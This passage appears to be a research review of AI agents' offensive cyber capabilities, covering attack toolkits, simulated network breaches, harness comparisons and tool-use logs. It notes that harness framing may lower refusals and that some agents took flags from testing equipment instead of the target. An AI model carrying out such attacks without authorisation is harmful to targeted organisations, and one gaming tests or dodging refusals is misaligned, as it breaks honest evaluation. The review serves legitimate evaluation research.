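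Other changes to the toolkit mattered less. Models without its record of the network and its suggested paths succeeded on one to five fewer of the ten networks. The choice of model made a modest difference, and small models with the toolkit generally beat large ones without it. On the Equifax network, the small Claude Haiku 3.5, using the toolkit, copied the contents of every database, while the larger Sonnet 4, using a shell, got a single file.

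The ordinary code is the reliable part of the toolkit. Singer and colleagues used Sonnet 3.5 as the planner in three networks and replaced the code behind all five tasks with Sonnet 3.5 agents, each limited to ten interactions per task. The planner failed on all three networks. When they replaced the code for only one task at a time, the results depended on the task. The planner succeeded on all three networks when an agent handled movement between computers and ordinary code handled the rest. Merves and colleagues similarly found no meaningful benefit in using different models for planning and execution. Dividing the work seems to help when the part that carries out the plan is more reliable than the model, and another language model may not be.

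But a large library of ready-made attacks is not enough without good planning either. Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, an automated attack program with over 1,000 actions and no language model. It made little progress on the ten networks and often attacked its own machine.

### The same network with only a shell

After a year of progress, models had less need for the toolkit. In a January 2026 post, *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax simulation with only a shell on a Kali machine. The older Sonnet 3.5 had the same kind of machine, so the two models had similar programs available.

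Sonnet 3.5 looked through files on its own computer, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 scanned the network in about two minutes, identified the application on a web server, and wrote a working attack on a published weakness in it from memory. It then found login keys on the web server and used them to reach the databases. With the Incalmo toolkit, Sonnet 3.5 could also do all this, because the toolkit supplied the scan and the attack.

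Anthropic takes the toolkit result as a sign that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning and lacked the technical skill. This is only partly convincing, because Sonnet 3.5 never looked for its target, which was the first strategic step. The toolkit's list of five available tasks, including scanning a network, outlines a normal attack. Seeing that list may have improved the model's plan, apart from any help the toolkit gave in carrying it out.

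Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials, but five trials are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. At the lower end, the chance of two or more successes in five trials is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%.

The interval rules out zero, which is enough for some purposes, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. The most lenient rule in the 40-network test counts a network as compromised whether two of five trials succeed or all five do. But a defender estimating how often such attacks would work needs the success rate, and five trials are too few to establish it.

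It is also unclear how complete the successes were. Schneier on Security's *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model could take all the simulated personal data, but Anthropic's step-by-step comparison lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit. The Sonnet 4.5 figure may come from only an excerpt of the run.

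On five of the nine networks in the follow-up, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. The Equifax network was a favourable case for working without it, because the network's main weakness was famous and had been public since 2017. A model that can write the attack from memory doesn't need a library that contains it. On a network where the weaknesses were less familiar, or where the hard part was moving between computers, the toolkit could still determine whether the model succeeded.

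### Newer models

Later models have completed longer attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. One range has a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other has a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with newer models, and also with the amount of computation each model could use during the attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

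In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to results quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These tests show fast progress in whole agents, but they provide little evidence about the value of tools because AISI compared models and computing budgets rather than sets of tools.

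The amount of computation matters in experiments that change the tools, because an agent with worse tools can sometimes compensate by trying more things, as the two models did when they lost a harness function. A toolkit might therefore look much more valuable under a small compute budget than under a large one. None of the experiments above measures the effect of a toolkit at several budgets.

### The Booz Allen index

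The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 American and Chinese models in *The Offensive Frontier* (September 2026). Each model controlled an attacking computer and issued commands one at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. A model's overall score is the average of two scores, one for how well it finds weaknesses in compiled programs and one for how far it gets in an attack on a defended company network.

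Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49. Of the 18 models, 17 got into the network, and four took full control of it at least once. Booz Allen then paired a model called only "Claude Sonnet" with an attack harness, which connected it to tools and memory and kept it on task. With this harness, it "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 5, the only Sonnet model in the ranking. It had come 15th with 13 points.

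This would be the most striking result, since it concerns a 2026 model and a network with defences, but Booz Allen doesn't report the model's score with the harness or the number of trials, and it describes the harness only in general terms. It also doesn't say which part of the index "rivaled" refers to. The Next Web says the harness closed a 67-point gap, which can be true only if it raised both scores. Sonnet 5 had scored 0 for finding weaknesses and 27 for the network attack, while Mythos had scored 74 and 86. If the harness had raised only the attack score, even to Mythos's 86, the index would have been (0 + 86) / 2 = 43, putting the model fourth, well behind Mythos.

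The harness may also have changed the model's willingness to carry out attacks more than its ability. Booz Allen notes that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out in another with different tools or framing. It doesn't say whether refusals lowered Sonnet 5's original score. If they did, part of the gain may have come from fewer refusals rather than better tools.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. It released the index together with a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, and it sells security services to organisations that would be more worried if cheap software could turn an ordinary model into a leading attacker. The finding may still be correct, and it agrees with the Incalmo experiments, but the commercial interest is a reason to want the missing details before relying on it.

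An October update suggests that the best models need no such help on this network. Booz Allen (2026) had tested 30 models by then, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. It gained full administrative control in every attempt, both with and without a stolen login, and again without any supporting software. The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of attempts. By the same method as above, a model that succeeds in three out of three attempts could have a true success rate as low as 29%, and one that succeeds in ten out of ten could have a rate as low as about 69%.

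### When tools make up for missing skill

Added tools raised success by about 10 points on CTFs and by far more on simulated networks. The length of the attacks may partly explain the difference. If an agent completes each step of a ten-step attack with probability 0.8, it finishes the attack with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If a toolkit raises the probability for each step to 0.99, the agent finishes 90% of the time. On a single-step task, the same improvement adds only 19 points. This calculation assumes that steps are independent and that agents can't retry, which isn't true of real attacks. But attacks on the networks in the Incalmo study took between 5 and 104 tasks, so small gains in reliability could compound over many tasks.

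The same arithmetic explains why a toolkit helps a better model less. An agent that completes each step with probability 0.97 finishes 74% of ten-step attacks, and raising that probability to 0.99 brings the figure to 90%. Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax network and Opus 5 on Booz Allen's both fit this pattern, because they could do much of what an older model had needed a toolkit to do. A toolkit would help them more on a longer or less familiar attack.

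Tools also add little if the agent can easily replace them. The agents that lost a Python function could still start Python from the shell, so they used more tokens but kept most of their success. A disassembler or a large library of attacks is much harder to replace with a short script. Removing a specialised program should therefore do more harm than removing a general one that the machine has a substitute for, and the harm should be greater for a model that can't write its own substitute. The joint exercise tested only the removal of general tools.

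Even with a good toolkit, models sometimes fail to use an action they need. Incalmo failed on three of the 40 networks because the model didn't realise that, after scanning from outside, it could find something new by scanning again from a computer inside. In other runs, the model reached one asset and stopped, although it could have used the toolkit to find paths to more. Singer and colleagues think that further training or a better path-finding service could help.

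The cleanest test would run the newest models on the same networks with only a shell, with a full set of installed programs, and with a toolkit, using enough trials to distinguish a 40% success rate from an 80% one. That would take roughly 25 or more trials for each combination of model, tools and network, compared with five in the Incalmo study. Singer and colleagues report that a trial costs up to $15, so 25 trials of one model with one set of tools on each of ten networks would cost up to $3,750. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the toolkit's advantage remains for current models. This matters to anyone who treats a shell-only score as the limit of what a model could do.

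## What logs show about the tools agents choose

To learn which programs agents pick when they have a choice, researchers have to read transcripts and count, and the results can depend on how they count.

### Counting programs

Suppose an agent has to summarise a list of fruit, and three runs produce this log:

```
Run 1 (solved)
  cat fruit.txt | grep red
  cat fruit.txt | grep green
  python3 tally.py

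Run 2 (solved)
  ls
  python3 tally.py
  python3 tally.py

Run 3 (failed)
  cat fruit.txt | grep red | grep -v apple
  cat fruit.txt | grep green | grep -v apple
  cat fruit.txt | grep blue | grep -v plum
  python3 tally.py
```

Here `cat` prints a file, `grep` selects the lines that contain a word (or, with `-v`, the lines that don't), `ls` lists files, and `python3` runs a script that the agent wrote. The vertical bar is a pipe, which passes one program's output to the next. Four ways of counting give these results:

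| | `cat` | `grep` | `python3` | `ls` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program on each line | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Every program on each line | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Runs that use the program at least once | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| First program on each line, solved runs only | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Which program ranks as most used depends on how a researcher counts. `cat` is most often the first program on a line, but `grep` appears most often overall. `python3` is the only program that appears in all three runs, and it is most often the first program on a line if the failed run is excluded.

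To count every program, a researcher has to split each line at the pipes and other symbols that join commands, except where those symbols appear inside quotation marks. Some programs exist only to start others, such as `sudo`, which runs the command after it with administrator rights. `sudo` was among the ten most used tools in *Capture the Flags* (2026), a study of nine models on 16 small security tasks, but the name alone doesn't show what the agents were doing.

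Tools that run inside scripts are harder to count. If `tally.py` starts a sorting program once for every line of a file, the log still contains only `python3`. To find the sorting program, the researcher has to read the script or have the machine record every program that starts. The name `python3` is also ambiguous because many security tools are Python scripts, which an agent can start the same way as its own code.

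Counting the calls to each harness function doesn't show these differences, because every line in the log above is a call to the same shell function. In *SCARVA* (2026), a study of agents that examine software supply chains for security problems, 1,330 of the 1,501 calls by the model Qwen 3.8 were shell commands. These included commands to read source code, build programs and run tests.

A program's name in a log doesn't prove that the program ran. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, examined systems for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. In one run, an agent failed to install a program that prepares attack data for websites, then issued a command with its name anyway. The shell displayed a prompt to install the program, and the run hung waiting for an answer. Pu, Li and colleagues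 (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, a study of Linux flaws, counted separately the runs that set a breakpoint, which tells a debugger to pause a program at a chosen place, and the runs that reached one. With one model, agents set breakpoints in 62 of 100 runs and reached at least one in 59.

Failed attempts can also dominate a count. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026), a study of two versions of the penetration-testing system PentestGPT, describes an agent that overlooked a password in a file's name and then spent about ten cycles guessing passwords. A tally of that run would make password guessing look like a favourite method. *Cyber-Agent-Flow* (Acosta, Nazim and colleagues) reports a run in which the agent repeated identical network scans and typed commands into the wrong console. A researcher can remove exact repeats, but that wouldn't remove a long series of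 slightly different guesses.

The results also depend on the denominator. Dividing by all calls gives a program's share of the agents' activity, but one long run can dominate that figure. The share of runs that use a program at least once limits this effect, and the share of tasks also corrects for some tasks having more attempts than others. Peng and colleagues averaged calls over solved targets only, which describes successful attacks but makes a system that solves only easy targets look efficient. The problem hardly arises with very short tasks, such as the 12 levels that GPT-4o solved with a single command in *Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2025).

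### The same programs in different harnesses

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, October 2026) allows a comparison of harnesses with the same model and main analysis programs. Lu and Chen gave four agents source code from real C and C++ projects and asked each to find a flaw and build an input that crashed the program. All four environments had the same debugger, two programs that can disassemble code, and a program that records a running program's requests to the operating system.

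Three of the agents used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Codex used GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted ten tasks without help, and again with each of four add-ons that were meant to save tokens, for 50 runs per agent:

| Agent | Solved without add-ons | Cost of those ten runs | Solved in all 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (DeepSeek) | 10 of 10 | $8.58 | 50 |
| Cybench's agent (DeepSeek) | 5 of 10 | $49.34 | 21 |
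| EnIGMA (DeepSeek) | 5 of 10 | $21.06 | 19 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 8 of 10 | $21.43 | 43 |

With the same model, OpenCode solved every task, while Cybench's agent solved half of them and cost more than five times as much. EnIGMA has special commands to start a debugger and decompile a program, while OpenCode has general functions for files and shell commands. So making specialised tools more visible was not enough to produce good results. The cause of the gap is uncertain because the harnesses differ in other ways. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench's agent and EnIGMA lose useful information when they cut off older parts of the conversation.

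The harness affected how agents divided their effort. EnIGMA used 60.3% of its tokens on finding and understanding code, compared with 39.7% for OpenCode. In 17 of EnIGMA's 50 runs and 17 of the Cybench agent's runs, there was no sign that the agent ever got a result from testing a candidate input, and all 34 runs failed. OpenCode had no runs without such a result.

These figures don't show how often each agent used the debugger or disassembled a program, because Lu and Chen labelled the 32,924 requests by purpose rather than by program. For example, a `grep` command that looks for a file gets a different label from one that tests an idea about a flaw. Purpose labels are more informative than a list of program names, but they depend on judgement. During checking, Lu and Chen moved 3,065 requests from "understanding code" to "reasoning about the flaw", which raised reasoning's share of tokens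 from 4.8% to 17.3%. Two people later labelled 200 requests without seeing the automatic labels, and their labels matched the automatic ones 94% of the time, so the final version is probably reasonable.

Trouble with calling tools explained few of the failures. Lu and Chen gave each of the 67 failed runs one point and divided it equally among the problems they found in that run. Reasoning about the flaw received 27 points, understanding code 19, and tool calls and their format only 3.5. One person assigned these causes, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But the low figure for tool calls is consistent with *Terminal Agents*, which found that malformed commands were rare in long runs.

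In 38 of the 160 runs with an add-on, the agent couldn't access the add-on, had no occasion to use it or didn't use what it returned. When EnIGMA had CodeGraph, an add-on for looking up which functions call which, its cost rose from $21.06 to $58.22 and the number of tasks it solved fell from five to two. Part of that change may be luck, because each combination of agent, add-on and task had only one run.

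The harness also affected results on web tasks. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran three general coding agents on 104 web challenges, with the same GPT-5 model and the same tools on Kali Linux. Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, while Pi solved 58 and then 46, and OpenCode solved 57 and then 54. Codex cost about 40 cents per solved task, nearly twice as much as the others. OpenCode's poor result suggests that no harness is best for every model and task.

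### Why plain web requests are so common

Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on 22 web targets. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs, including logs from follow-up experiments.

Designers usually let the model run Python code and shell commands. Many also supply standard security programs, such as port scanners and programs that look for hidden web pages. Some add interactive tools, such as browsers and attack consoles, which keep a session open and need new input as they run. Agents in successful runs still relied mainly on plain web requests, Python and the shell.

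In Peng and colleagues' tests, the coding agent Kimi CLI used `curl` for 46% of its calls on the easy targets it solved and 54% on the medium ones. `curl` is a program that sends web requests, the messages a browser sends to fetch a page or submit a form, and it lets an agent set their content. An agent can use it to look at a page, try a login and check whether an attack worked, while many security programs do only one of these jobs.

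The test and the designers' choices partly explain this pattern. Every target was a website, so agents had less use for programs for attacking other services or moving between computers. One system, LuaN1aoAgent, has a built-in function for web requests and instructs the model to use it first for single probes. The logs also group calls differently across systems. Most calls by the other coding agent, Claude Code, appear under the name of its terminal function, so web requests sent with `curl` are not listed separately from other commands.

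On harder targets, most systems made many more calls but used roughly the same mix of tools. SickHackShark, for example, averaged 155 calls on the easy targets it solved and 506 on the hard ones, while `curl` and Python each stayed at about 18% to 27% of its calls. Across systems, more calls did not mean better results, and one system that averaged 801 calls on hard targets had a low overall score. *SCARVA* likewise found no evidence that agents with more calls performed better.

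A log shows which tools a model prefers only if the harness lets the model choose them. CTFSOLVER, the highest-scoring system in Peng and colleagues' main comparison, automatically runs ready-made attack scripts on every page it finds. A count of tool use that included those scripts would partly measure the designers' preferences.

Lovelace and colleagues used the opposite design, in which tools run only when the agent asks for them. The agent may use a targeted program once it has found something specific to attack, such as an input field that seems to pass text to a database, but not a broad scanner that does most of the assessment by itself. The model therefore requested every program in the log, but the log can't show whether it would have preferred a broad scanner.

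Under this rule, the newer version of PentestGPT, with Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three test machines in every trial that counted. The older version, with Kimi K2.5, solved one machine and completed about half of the steps on the other two. The versions differ in both model and harness, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap. The newer version's success shows that an agent can solve these machines without a broad scanner, although its model may have been trained on published solutions to them.

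### Guessing the flaw

*Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar's 2026 audit for the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes how agents looked for weaknesses in 54 web targets when nobody gave them a method. The models received a short instruction to attack each website, but no source code or hints.

The agents mostly skipped the survey a human tester would normally do first, which lists a site's pages and services before testing them one by one. In most successful runs, the model recognised a likely flaw in a particular part of the site and tested for it directly. One model wrote "this is classic SSRF", referring to a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Koyalwar doesn't count the programs that agents ran, but this behaviour would help explain why web requests are so common, because an agent that suspects a particular flaw can often test for it with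 one request.

Koyalwar also read 54 failed runs by hand. In 46, the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish the attack. Only one run failed because the agent hadn't found the flaw. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because it hadn't encoded an ampersand in a web form. Another read the correct server name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. A third named the right technique three times over forty turns and did something else each time. The ampersand mistake resembles the errors in KaliBench, where models often chose the right program but got its arguments wrong.

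The 54 failed runs are a separate count from the 54 targets, and they are probably not all the failures. Kimi K3 missed 9 targets, and two other models from one family solved 32 and 26. If both attempted every target, the three models' misses would total 59. Koyalwar counted only failures in an "admissible set", and the written summary doesn't explain what made a failure admissible. If the selection left out runs in which agents made little progress, 46 of 54 overstates how often agents found the flaw.

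Koyalwar concludes that guessing was cheaper and faster than a systematic survey. The summary gives no results for agents that had to survey first, so this is a plausible interpretation rather than a measured difference. Guessing should also work unusually well on test targets, because their designers built each one around a particular flaw. Most pages on a large real website may have no flaw to guess.

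Other agents have surveyed too much. Lovelace and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 three times on a longer target. It planned 56 to 59 tasks in each run, almost all of them to list or test parts of the system. The final records of two runs contained no tasks for exploiting a flaw, and the third contained four. No run got into the system. PentestGPT makes the model choose from a fixed set of task types, including "discover", "enumerate" and "test". That structure may have encouraged surveying, while Koyalwar's short prompt left the model free to guess.

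Half of the solved runs in Koyalwar's audit departed from the intended route, some by finding a different attack. Agents got the flag in six challenges without any exploitation, and in several runs they took it from the testing equipment instead of the target. A successful run is therefore not always evidence that the programs in its log suited the intended attack.

The audit was also limited in its commercial models, which all came from Anthropic and went up to Opus 4.8. Koyalwar couldn't include the newer Mythos and Fable models because their safeguards blocked the work. Closed models provide only summaries of their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why they chose an action. Koyalwar also treats every solve rate as a minimum, since a different prompt or a larger budget might have turned some failures into successes.

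ProjectDiscovery makes security tools, and the audit's call for better ways to monitor agents could help sell them. The audit also found that agents did well without a systematic survey, which is less helpful to a company that makes scanners. Other researchers would still need the full logs to check how Koyalwar classified the runs.

### An existing program or a script

The strongest evidence on this choice comes from Pu and colleagues, who gave agents the fixes for 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent had to write code that crashed an unfixed version of the kernel. The researchers compared GPT-5.1 Codex Max set to high reasoning with GPT-5.1 Codex set to medium.

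When programs for configuring the kernel's network functions were available, agents used them in 31 of the 56 successful results from the stronger set-up and 27 of the 47 from the other. Pu and colleagues then removed the programs, told the agents not to use them and blocked attempts to run them. Use fell almost to zero, and agents wrote C code that communicated with the kernel directly.

The stronger set-up's success rate fell from 56% to 46%, while the other's rose from 47% to 50%. Neither change was statistically significant, but a substantial loss is still possible for the stronger set-up. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for its change goes from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 4. When Pu and colleagues repeated the original test unchanged, the stronger set-up's success rate was 52%, so part of the drop could easily be chance.

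An agent might prefer an existing program because it doesn't then have to understand the format of the data the program produces. While trying to trigger one flaw, an agent first wrote its own message to the kernel but got the format wrong. It then triggered the flaw by using an installed program that produced the message correctly. When that program was missing, the agent read the kernel's source code, found its mistake and fixed its own code.

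Peng and colleagues saw a similar substitution when they compared two versions of CyberStrikeAI, with 30 and 115 tools. In the smaller version, Python's share of calls rose from 11.2% on easy targets to 29.3% on medium ones. In the larger version, agents relied more on specialised security programs as targets became harder. The two versions scored almost the same, at 55 and 58 points.

More tools did not always help the agent find the right one. On one target, the version with more tools failed without ever calling a program designed for the relevant kind of flaw, while the version with fewer tools succeeded. This is only one case, but it shows that an agent's use of Python doesn't necessarily mean it lacked a suitable program.

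A harness can also push agents toward scripts. Tinyctfer, which is built on Claude Code, makes the model test attacks through Python instead of typing commands. Peng and colleagues found that it scored lower than Claude Code with an ordinary terminal. On one target, the agent with the terminal sent a request with `curl` and immediately saw an error message listing the forbidden characters. Tinyctfer's script recorded only that the website had blocked the attempt, so the model didn't have the information it needed to correct its request. The same model may also write scripts more often in one harness than in another. GPT-5.2 used Python for 32% of its calls in one system but only 3% in CTFSOLVER, which offered more specialised functions.

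Harder material can also change which tools agents use. The original tasks in *Capture the Flags* involve short Python programs, and `python3` accounted for 42% of all tool uses on them. The researchers then made the programs longer and more complicated without changing their function. Total tool use nearly doubled, from 4,440 to 8,776. Agents ran more Python, but its share fell to 33% because they also made much more use of existing programs that search text and print selected lines. `grep`, which had not been among the ten most used tools, was used 1,786 times. The agents seem to have used these programs to find the relevant code and Python to work on it. These totals combine all models and runs, so agents that made many calls influenced them more.

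Dhakal and colleagues argue that scripts suit web attacks because an agent often has to send many similar requests, examine each response and use one result in the next step. A short program can do all this in a loop. `curl` is simpler for a single request. The explanation is sensible, but Dhakal and colleagues don't report how often their agents made each choice.

Most of the evidence comes from websites, small programs and one set of kernel flaws, so it provides little information about attacks across a whole network, where existing programs may be harder to replace. Counts of Python use often combine an agent's own code with ready-made tools. Logs also rarely show whether an agent considered an existing program before writing a script.

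Frequent use is also a poor measure of how much an agent needs a program. Pu and colleagues' agents set debugger breakpoints in about 60% of runs, but removing the debugger lowered the success rate by only one point in the stronger of two set-ups and not at all in the other. When the researchers instead removed prompt instructions such as testing ideas before accepting them, the number of successful runs with breakpoints fell from 33 to 5 in the stronger set-up and from 38 to 1 in the other. Success rates fell by six points and one point, respectively. The prompt, rather than the task, therefore seems to have caused much of the debugging in the original logs.

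## Differences between model families

An agent's tool use depends heavily on its harness and prompt, so a fair comparison of model families has to give every model the same set-up. Even then, testing only one model from each family can't show whether a pattern is common to the family or specific to that model.

### Nine models from two developers

The UK AI Security Institute's study of nine models on 71 CTFs produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two anonymous developers, and the institute labeled them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, from oldest to newest. The developers released them between February 2024 and May 2025, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Every model could call the same five functions and use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

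Seven of the nine models mainly called the shell function. A2 called the Python function much more often than the others did. The remaining model made 80% of its calls to the function for submitting answers.

That last figure probably reflects refusals rather than a preference for a tool. A chart caption attributes it to B1, but according to the text, B4 called the submission function 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. In roughly 30% of its attempts, B4 filled about 800 messages with little except variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually sent through the submission function, so the caption probably names the wrong model. From the call counts alone, B4 would appear to be constantly guessing flags.

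A2 preferred Python, while developer A's other models mainly used the shell. But the function counts may understate the other models' Python use. When the institute's researchers read a sample of transcripts, they found that A2, A3 and A4 all built up Python scripts step by step and wrote their reasoning in the comments. A3 and A4 could have run such scripts through the shell, so they may have differed from A2 more in which function they used to run Python than in how much Python they ran.

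The models also failed in different ways. On hard tasks, A1, B2 and B3 tended to stop working and write long messages saying the task was impossible or asking the user for help. B1 repeated itself, and A4 switched back and forth between approaches. B1, B2 and B3 called a function in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the instructions were to call one in every message.

Many of these habits depended more on a model's age than on its developer. When the institute used a language model to scan attempts at 20 tasks for refusals and resignations, it found almost none from A4 or B5, the newest model from each developer. Newer models also submitted fewer answers, even though they solved more tasks. B5 still had a problem of its own, since 31% of its transcripts contained a warning about its developer's usage policy. (The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*,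 a shorter account, attributes the policy warnings and a 10% refusal rate to two different models, while the full account attributes both to B5.)

### Security tools on a graphical desktop

*HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents, which view screenshots and respond with mouse clicks and typing. The agents attacked 36 websites from existing CTF collections, using a Kali machine with over 20 security tools, and had 30 steps per task. The study tested six models, but its main table of tool use covers only the four from Anthropic.

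Each model attempted every task with three screen formats: a plain screenshot, a screenshot with a text description of the page's elements, and a screenshot with marked regions. This table combines the three formats:

| | Runs that used any security tool | Tools per run | Attempts solved, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 4.6 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 0.7 | 0 |
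| Claude Opus 4 | 34% | 0.6 | 5 |

The four models mostly agreed on which tools to use. The most used tool was always `dirb`, which looks for hidden pages and folders on a website. DirBuster, a graphical program for the same job, came second in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and format. The models differed much more in how often they used tools, with a sevenfold range in tools per run.

Ren and colleagues conclude that each model's own strategy influenced tool use more than its size or the screen format did. Their results support this for size, since Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4 but used tools about equally often. But the screen format did affect these two models. Both used tools in 44% of runs with a plain screenshot, compared with 17% for Sonnet 4 and 19% for Opus 4 with marked regions.

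A model's age could explain the differences in tool use at least as well as its strategy. Ren and colleagues say that smaller or earlier models used tools more selectively, but in their table the oldest model used the most tools and each later generation used fewer. Since all four models are from one family, the table can't show whether other developers' models changed in the same way.

Heavier tool use did not bring more success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the most tools but succeeded in only four attempts, while 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 11 with about half as many tools. In the logs, agents often ran one scanner after another with nearly identical settings, or switched tools after a small error instead of fixing it. These results don't show that using fewer tools helps, since Sonnet 4 used few and solved nothing.

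The models also solved too few tasks to be ranked. With a plain screenshot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four of the 36 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved none. If the two models were equally good and solved four tasks between them, one of them would solve all four by chance about 11% of the time.

### A hundred runs per model

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, repeated a single task far more often than the institute or Ren and colleagues did. In March 2026, Erdem ran each of four models 100 times against the same deliberately vulnerable machine. It had a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login service with a weak password, and a file server that let anyone read a file of passwords. Each run had up to 25 steps. The models were small or already old by then. They ended their runs as follows:

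| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into all three services | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
| Lost to overloaded servers | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Declared the attack complete too early | 0 | 0 | 21 | 52 |
| Gave up within three steps | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Ran out of steps | 0 | 7 | 23 | 3 |

Claude's 39 failures occurred because Anthropic's servers were overloaded and the harness didn't retry the failed requests. An earlier draft of the study counted these overload errors as safety refusals and reported a refusal rate of 42%. Erdem later read the logs and found no refusals by the model.

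If the lost runs count as failures, Claude ranks well below Gemini. But all 58 of Claude's runs without overload errors succeeded. By the exact method used earlier for small samples, its success rate without the outage would be at least 94%, compared with 85% for Gemini. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether runs lost to a server fault count as failures.

Gemini's eight early exits had a different cause. The target did not respond to the signal that a network scanner sends to check whether a machine is on, so the scanner reported that the target seemed to be down. Gemini then gave up instead of using the scanner's option to skip that check. Errors of this kind were also common in KaliBench.

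Erdem's study provides little evidence about which tools models prefer, because the prompt named a scanner, a database attack program, a password guesser and a file transfer program. The prompt also gave an order of attack, with the web shop first and the file server last. Claude and Gemini usually started with the web shop, but Qwen started with the file server in 63% of runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 82%. Erdem doesn't try to explain this difference.

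By starting with the file server, some models found passwords that they then tried on the login service. Qwen did this in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%. Claude and Gemini never did.

The order of attack explains this difference better than unequal conversation histories, which Erdem suggests as a possible cause. Models that started with the web shop tried to guess the login password before they had found the file. Qwen, which ran locally, kept its full history, while the harness cut the other models' histories to the opening messages and about the last five exchanges. But GPT-4o-mini had the same short history as Claude and Gemini and still reused passwords in about half of its runs. The longer history may still have helped Qwen, since a model can't reuse a password that is no longer in its context. A rerun with equal histories could test this.

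Erdem also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1.0 for Claude and 0.3 for the others, and therefore leaves Claude out when comparing how much the models varied between runs. Among the other three, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of attack phases in 100 runs, Qwen 69 and Gemini 48. With this much variation, one or two runs could easily misrepresent a model's usual approach.

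### Recognising a model from its attack

If models have strong habits, a defender might be able to identify an attacker's model from its behaviour. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether AI agents would still leave the patterns that analysts use to tell hacking groups apart. They told agents to imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, and ran 20 experiments on two simulated networks, each with an AI defender.

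The agents began by scanning, looking for services and guessing passwords, whichever group they imitated. Some differences appeared later, on the network where the agents got far enough to show them. On that network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used were in the documented profile of the group they were imitating. But many groups share the same common techniques, so a high match with one profile doesn't mean that an agent resembled that group more than the others. Balassone and colleagues conclude that patterns of techniques will become less useful for identifying attackers, partly because an agent could imitate another country's group.

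Balassone and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in the same harness for every attacker, so their experiments can't show whether model families differ. They acknowledge that other families might behave differently. Their results suggest that a model's first actions change little when the prompt gives it a different identity.

Seven of the 11 authors work at Alias Robotics, which developed both the agents' framework and one of the two defending models. Another author works at the company that supplied the simulated networks. The competing interests declaration nevertheless lists "None". A finding that individuals can now imitate state hackers could help sell security products, so replication by researchers without these ties would be valuable.

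In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) compared 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.6 and ten from Chinese developers, but none from Google. They built decoy services that required an attacking agent to state its model's name or write short texts, such as a maintenance notice, before it could continue. The combined method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected text.

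Most of that accuracy came from agents giving their real names. From the text alone, the method was right in 36% to 54% of runs, depending on the decoy and on whether it had already seen the agent's harness and task. Random guessing would be right in about 7%. The models therefore have recognisable writing habits, which the method detects by comparing short sequences of letters. One decoy also recorded shell commands, but Pasquini and colleagues have not yet used them to identify models.

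Trace, an earlier system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, provides more direct evidence about commands. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identified an attacker's model family from shell commands in 98% of sessions. However, Ediga and Chattopadhyay tested only seven models, one per family, in a single scenario, so the system may have recognised individual models rather than families. It may also have relied more on how the models wrote commands than on which programs they chose.

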